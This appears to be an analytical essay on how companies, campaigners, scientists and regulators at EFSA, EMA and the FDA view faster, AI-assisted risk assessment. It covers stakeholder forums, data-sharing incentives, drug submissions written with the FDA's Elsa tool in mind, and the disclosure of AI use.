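In EFSA's record of a 2025 forum on faster risk assessment, nobody asks for a minimum time for checking AI output. The companies, scientists and campaigners who follow the agency's work have said much more about how long assessments take than about how well people check the software. Most of their views are recorded in position papers or in agencies' write-ups of meetings they organised. These sources reliably show what an organisation asks for, but not how many of its members agree, and people who distrust the process may not attend the meetings.

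### The argument about speed

EFSA holds a yearly Stakeholder Forum with organisations that have registered to follow its work. Each organisation could send two people to the forum in Brussels on 24 November 2025 (Lallier, 2025, *Stakeholder Forum 2025*). EFSA (2025) counted 105 participants, including Commission officials and its own staff. Five panellists discussed whether speed is compatible with a high level of consumer protection.

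| Panellist | Speaking for | Cause of delay, or remedy | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Berend | European Commission | Too few staff at EFSA and in member states | Simpler procedures at the same level of safety |
| Agustín Reyna | BEUC (consumer organisations) | Poor applications | No loss of scientific rigour |
| Angeliki Lysimachou | PAN Europe (pesticide campaigners) | Missing data in dossiers | Stricter data requirements and more transparency |
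| Max Schulman | COPA-COGECA (farmers) | Closer cooperation, using farmers' own data | Timely access to effective products |
| Claire Skentelbery | EuropaBio (biotechnology companies) | Advice before submission | Predictable, efficient assessments |

The disagreement was about who causes the delay, and nobody argued for lower standards. EFSA's figures on questions on hold for applicants partly support Reyna and Lysimachou. If they are right, tools for screening abstracts will not shorten the wait much.

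Companies put more of the blame on the system. Six days before the forum, 24 trade associations complained to the Commission that complex and unpredictable assessments drive investment out of Europe. Their letter, Euroseeds' *Urgent Action for a More Efficient EU Risk Assessment* (2025), does not mention AI, but Nikolaus Kriz, EFSA's director, offered AI as an answer to demands like theirs. He told the forum that EFSA has about 600 staff, or 1,200 people with its outside experts, and cannot keep up without digital tools.

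The signatories also want the Commission to guide "risk evaluations" so that regulatory outcomes reflect strategic policy priorities as well as science. Few people would object if that means telling EFSA which questions are urgent. But if it means letting policy influence the answers, the request conflicts with EU law, which has required since 2002 that risk assessment be kept separate from decision-making.

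AI came up mainly in a data breakout session chaired by a dairy industry representative. Participants thought AI could help companies assess the hazards of their own substances and prepare applications, and help EFSA and member states produce faster and more consistent assessments. EFSA's summary includes no questions about error rates. *EU Agri-Food Stakeholders Discuss Upcoming Regulatory Reforms at EFSA Forum* (Henderson, 2025) follows that summary closely, so the trade press doesn't provide much of a check on it.

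### Computer evidence that every panel would accept

Food manufacturers are more specific about the evidence they want EFSA to accept. Their trade association, FoodDrinkEurope, calls for the routine use of new approach methodologies, with animal tests as a last resort, in its April 2026 position paper, *Advancing the integration of New Approach Methodologies (NAMs) in food safety*. FoodDrinkEurope refers to computational approaches and never to AI, but the methods it would benefit from include QSAR models and automated read-across.

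Its main complaint is that EFSA's panels treat such evidence differently. Uncertainty about whether a panel will accept the evidence can be enough to lead a company to test on animals. Suppose an animal study costs €100,000, and a panel's refusal to accept a computer prediction would delay a product at a cost of €1 million. The company can expect to save money by relying on the prediction only if it thinks the chance of refusal is below 10%. A panel that accepts most predictions may therefore still receive animal studies if companies can't foresee which ones it will refuse.

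FoodDrinkEurope also argues that some panels didn't need the animal studies in the dossier to reach their conclusions. It says they relied instead on read-across or on the threshold of toxicological concern, an intake so low that harm is unlikely even from an untested substance. The association doesn't say which opinions it means or how many there are. Panels also can't be sure that a study was unnecessary until they have read it. In the sucralose assessment, a two-year rat study supplied the reference point, and no computer model could have replaced it.

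FoodDrinkEurope proposes "safe spaces" in which companies could ask EFSA about a new method before submitting a dossier. At the forum, Reyna accepted that such advice is useful but warned that it must not take staff away from assessments. Advice that prevents a rejected dossier saves far more time than it takes, but advice about a product that never reaches EFSA uses staff time without saving any.

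Some commentary on EFSA's September 2026 position paper also treats predictability as the main benefit. Jérôme Le Bloch of the regulatory consultancy Nutraveris told Nicolle that the paper gives companies valuable insight into where European regulatory science is going. Consultants are paid to help companies prepare for new requirements, so one would expect him to read the paper as a forecast.

### Pooling data with competitors

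Food companies could also use AI to find hazards in their own test results, but most have too few results to learn much about rare events. If a contaminant turns up in one batch in 50,000 and a company tests 10,000 batches a year, it will see a case about once every five years. Fifty such companies together would see ten a year.

Researchers led by Linda Kalunga at Cornell University asked 27 executives, food safety directors and managers what prevents such pooling. The interviewees worked in dairy, meat, produce, food manufacturing and testing laboratories. Food Ingredients First's *AI’s food safety potential faces trust and data barriers, finds Cornell study* reports that they saw clear benefits, including earlier warnings, better predictive models and analyses that small firms could not afford alone. They also worried about losing control of the data, about people misinterpreting it and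 about attracting regulators' attention. One said that data without reliable protection "can be used as a weapon against me".

Kalunga says companies hesitate because each one alone bears the risk of sharing its data, while the benefits spread across the industry. This can stop a pool that would help everyone, as in an invented example where twenty companies consider sharing. Each company's data is worth €10,000 to every member of the pool, including itself, but sharing exposes the contributor to an expected loss of €50,000.

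| What the company does | Gain from the pool | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, as do the other 19 | €200,000 | €50,000 | €150,000 |
| Withholds its data but still sees the results | €190,000 | €0 | €190,000 |
| Shares alone | €10,000 | €50,000 | −€40,000 |

Each company does best by withholding its data, whatever the others do, so nobody shares or gains anything. Restricting the results to contributors would remove the advantage of withholding, but each company would still have to trust that the others would join. The interviewees suggested that universities, industry bodies or independent platforms could help set rules on ownership, privacy and use. Such rules would reduce the expected loss from sharing. If that loss fell below €10,000 in this example, a company would gain by sharing even if no others did. Some small manufacturers keep their records in spreadsheets or on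 paper, a technical problem that rules would not solve.

Twenty-seven interviews can show why companies hesitate, but they are too few to estimate how many do. Kalunga was surprised by how openly people talked, although the most secretive companies were probably the least likely to agree to an interview. Cornell's institute for digital agriculture and an AI institute funded by the US Department of Agriculture supported the study. Both institutes promote the technology, but the researchers covered the objections at length.

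### Medicines companies and the wish for templates

Medicines companies have a standing forum on AI. Twenty-two industry associations attended its first meeting, in November 2025, and EMA asked them to agree on 12 permanent representatives (EMA, 2025). The group meets two to four times a year for 90 minutes and is not allowed to discuss individual products.

In February 2026 six associations asked for templates, checklists and worked examples to supplement general principles, and for lighter rules where the risk is low, according to EMA (2026). They also wanted to know which uses of generative AI are acceptable in a submission and what a company must disclose about them. For manufacturing, they asked for more freedom, including the possible use of LLMs in critical steps if a robust risk framework supported it. Regulators were already revising their draft rules on AI in manufacturing after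 receiving about 1,300 public comments.

The regulators replied that they were still listening and had no position yet. They warned that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context, and that companies are responsible for complying. The disagreement is about what guidance can do. A template can list the facts a company should record about a model, such as its version, training data and test results, but the company can't use it to decide whether 95% sensitivity is good enough, because that depends on whether a mistake means a repeated blood test or a death at home. Companies would probably gain most from a common template for recording the facts, with acceptable performance judged case by case.

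EMA's *Agenda* (2026) shows that the industry speakers in June came from EUCOPE, which represents smaller pharmaceutical and biotechnology firms, and EFPIA, which represents the large research-based ones. They asked how regulators would rate risk, how much validation regulators would expect and how companies should oversee models that keep changing (EMA, 2026). EMA aims to complete its guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027. Until then, a company planning a trial has to work from the 2024 reflection paper and the general principles that EMA published with the FDA.

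Companies that sell the same drug in Europe and the United States also worry about diverging rules. EFPIA wants health authorities to align their approaches globally, and industry speakers in June strongly supported early convergence through the international bodies that harmonise technical requirements for medicines. The regulators' steering group took a different view two weeks later. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) record that proposals for international guidance are emerging but that progress on European guidance comes first. Companies will therefore get European rules sooner but may have to adapt to international ones later.

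The steering group also heard early results from a survey on AI in monitoring the safety of medicines. Regulators and companies both responded, and human oversight ranked as the most critical topic for guidance. The minutes don't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. The ranking also doesn't show what kind of oversight respondents want. For example, a company might want permission to check only a sample of AI-processed side-effect reports, while a regulator might want a person to read every one.

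The group met again on 5 October 2026. The Dutch trade magazine ICT&health reports that the agenda covered AI innovation in Europe, compatible data formats, international cooperation and clinical development, and that industry was invited to describe opportunities and regulatory obstacles. The magazine stresses that the group is a forum for dialogue and imposes no binding requirements.

### Writing for an AI reader

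In the United States, drug companies have begun to adapt their submissions to Elsa, the FDA's AI assistant, without instructions from the agency. Steven Bulera, a chief scientific officer at Charles River Laboratories, which runs animal studies for drug companies, worries that Elsa could "flag findings that a human would accept as nondrug-related". Tsang reports in *Drug developers rethink submission strategies amidst FDA’s new AI tool* that Bulera's clients had started to ask about such background findings after submitting their applications.

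Background findings are common. Suppose a laboratory compares 40 measurements, such as organ weights and blood counts, in dosed and undosed rats, and calls a difference significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. The laboratory should expect about two significant differences even if the drug does nothing. An experienced toxicologist will usually dismiss an isolated difference that does not grow with the dose. Software that lists every significant result will include that difference, and the company has to find data on untreated rats to explain it. Bulera advises study directors to address such findings in the original report.

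His account is an early sign of a problem, but it does not show that Elsa caused the questions. A cautious reviewer, or a new one after the 2025 staff cuts, might have asked the same questions. Some of them may also have been justified, because a real effect can look like background.

Brandon Rice of Weave Bio, a company that uses LLMs to prepare applications, told Tsang that ambiguous wording can lead a model to the wrong answer. The lawyer Brynn Stanley replied, in effect, that clear writing has always helped human reviewers too, but that they cope with ambiguity better than software does. Clear writing has a drawback when the reader is an LLM, because a confident sentence in the summary, such as "the liver findings were unrelated to treatment", is what a search tool finds and repeats. Companies could improve their chances, without writing anything false, by placing their own interpretation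 where the model will pick it up. Reviewers can guard against this by forming a view of the tables before they ask Elsa about them.

After Elsa's launch, the law firm Morgan Lewis advised companies to prepare to contest AI-generated findings and to supply data that lets people trace and check them. It also suggested recording any decline in the accuracy or quality of the FDA's communications. If many companies pooled such records, outsiders would have a rough measure of Elsa's mistakes, which the FDA has not published. The records would capture false alarms better than missed hazards, because a company will complain about a false alarm but may never know that Elsa missed a hazard in its dossier, and has little reason to report it.

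### A weak voice for academic scientists

EFSA's Stakeholder Bureau, an advisory body, has one representative for each of seven categories of organisation. At its October 2025 meeting, Kriz said that EFSA already used LLMs to sift the literature and that all material leaving EFSA must go through validation and expert judgement (EFSA, 2025). Lorraine Maltby, who represents academia, was not fully reassured. She said that AI can generate misleading information and asked for safeguards and expert judgement.

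Kriz's rule covers only what leaves EFSA, so it does not apply to papers that an LLM has discarded. Maltby's request for safeguards could cover them, but the record of her remarks is a single sentence with no specific safeguard in it.

Maltby also told the meeting that the academic group was not functioning and that academics took part less than campaign groups did. The participant list for the Bureau's next meeting, in April 2026, includes no academics. Academics have less to gain than a company with a product at stake, and the time they spend preparing for meetings does not count as research. The organised response of scientists to AI at EFSA therefore consists largely of one person's remarks.

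The scientists who sit on EFSA's panels have more influence, but they have said little publicly about AI. Laurence Castle, who chairs the panel that assessed sucralose, addressed the Management Board in June 2026. EFSA (2026) records a discussion of the backlog in re-evaluating additives and of possible links between additives, ultra-processed foods and chronic disease, with no mention of AI. EFSA's new authorship rules come from its staff and do not show how panel members feel about signing text that a model helped to draft.

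The toxicologists Hartung, Hoffmann and Whaley put more emphasis than Maltby on the weaknesses of human appraisal, though Hartung worked on Luechtefeld's read-across software and so has a professional stake in automation. The two positions are compatible if an agency tests people and software on the same studies and publishes both error rates.

### Consumer and environmental groups

Consumer and environmental groups have mostly criticised haste, weak data and industry influence. These objections also apply to AI, but the groups have rarely raised them about it. EFSA's *Digitalisation in food risk assessment* lists Inês Ajuda of Eurogroup for Animals as co-chair of a workshop on digital tools and the trustworthiness of AI at the 2024 forum, though the group's opinion is not recorded. Good computer models spare animals from testing, which gives animal welfare groups a reason to welcome them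 that pesticide campaigners do not have. After the same forum, EFA (2024), a federation of allergy patients, asked how to balance efficiency and transparency with robust regulation.

Lysimachou told the Bureau in October 2025 that several campaign groups had felt under-represented at the previous forum and doubted whether it was worth attending. The limit of two people per organisation favours interests that are represented by many organisations. If all 24 associations that signed the November letter had registered, they could have sent 48 people, while BEUC, which speaks for consumer organisations across Europe, could send two.

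Counting organisations can also mislead because a demand that comes up three times may have come from the same organisation each time. EuropaBio signed the letter, sat on the forum's panel and was one of the six associations that told EMA in February what they wanted. AESGP, which represents makers of non-prescription medicines and food supplements, also signed the letter and spoke to EMA.

Environmental groups suspect that such imbalances are deliberate. In January 2026, EEB accused the Commission of filling a meeting on livestock policy with industry representatives, eight of whom it had added at short notice as "external experts" (*EU Livestock Strategy talks in EBAF undermined before they begin*, 2026). EEB is a party to this dispute, which did not concern EFSA or AI. Still, the dispute helps explain why campaigners might hear "faster assessment with AI" as an industry demand, even though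 the companies' letter never asked for AI.

These groups also have formal power at EFSA through its Management Board. Consumer organisations, environmental groups and farmers each had a representative at the Board's June 2026 meeting, while the industry seat was empty. The Board asked EFSA for an annual update on the speed of risk assessment, and it could also ask for an annual report on AI errors.

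The strategy for 2028–2034 offers another opportunity to comment. EFSA replaced the 2026 forum with a half-day online workshop on the draft strategy, planned for 12 October, and will hold a public consultation in 2027 (EFSA, 2026). The food industry's representative objected to losing the face-to-face meeting. An online event costs less to attend, which may help small campaign groups and universities more than trade associations with offices in Brussels.

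### Trust, secrecy and disclosure

EFSA told the Bureau in April 2026 that its annual survey showed high trust among stakeholders, who still wanted faster and clearer communication. However, satisfaction with its risk assessments has fallen, according to EFSA's planning figures. The two results are compatible if people can trust an agency and still find its work unsatisfactory, as many probably do. The trust result comes from people who already deal with EFSA, and it does not concern AI.

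There appears to be no published survey on whether AI would change the public's trust in food safety advice. A pollster could test this by showing everyone the same EFSA conclusion and telling half of them that AI had helped to select the studies. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference in trust of more than about four percentage points would be unlikely to be chance. A third group could also be told that an expert had checked a sample of the rejected studies, which would show whether people care about the checking or only about the AI.

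The groups disagree more sharply about confidentiality than about AI. Companies at the 2025 forum made confidentiality a condition of talking to EFSA early about new products, while Lysimachou called for more transparency. EFPIA wants policies that balance openness about models and datasets with the protection of innovation. If a company supports an application with a toxicity model trained on its own unpublished tests, publishing them would help its competitors, but campaigners couldn't otherwise check whether the training data included a chemical like the one in question. EFSA could examine the full data and publish a description of the chemicals and the error rates, but campaigners would then have to trust EFSA's interpretation.

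Disclosing the agency's own use of AI is much easier, because naming a screening program doesn't reveal any company's secrets. It would help both applicants who want to contest an opinion and consumer groups that doubt it. EFSA already discloses AI use for its Management Board. The June 2026 minutes include a notice that staff used AI-assisted transcriptions and reviewed them, and anyone who doubts the wording can listen to the recordings on EFSA's website.
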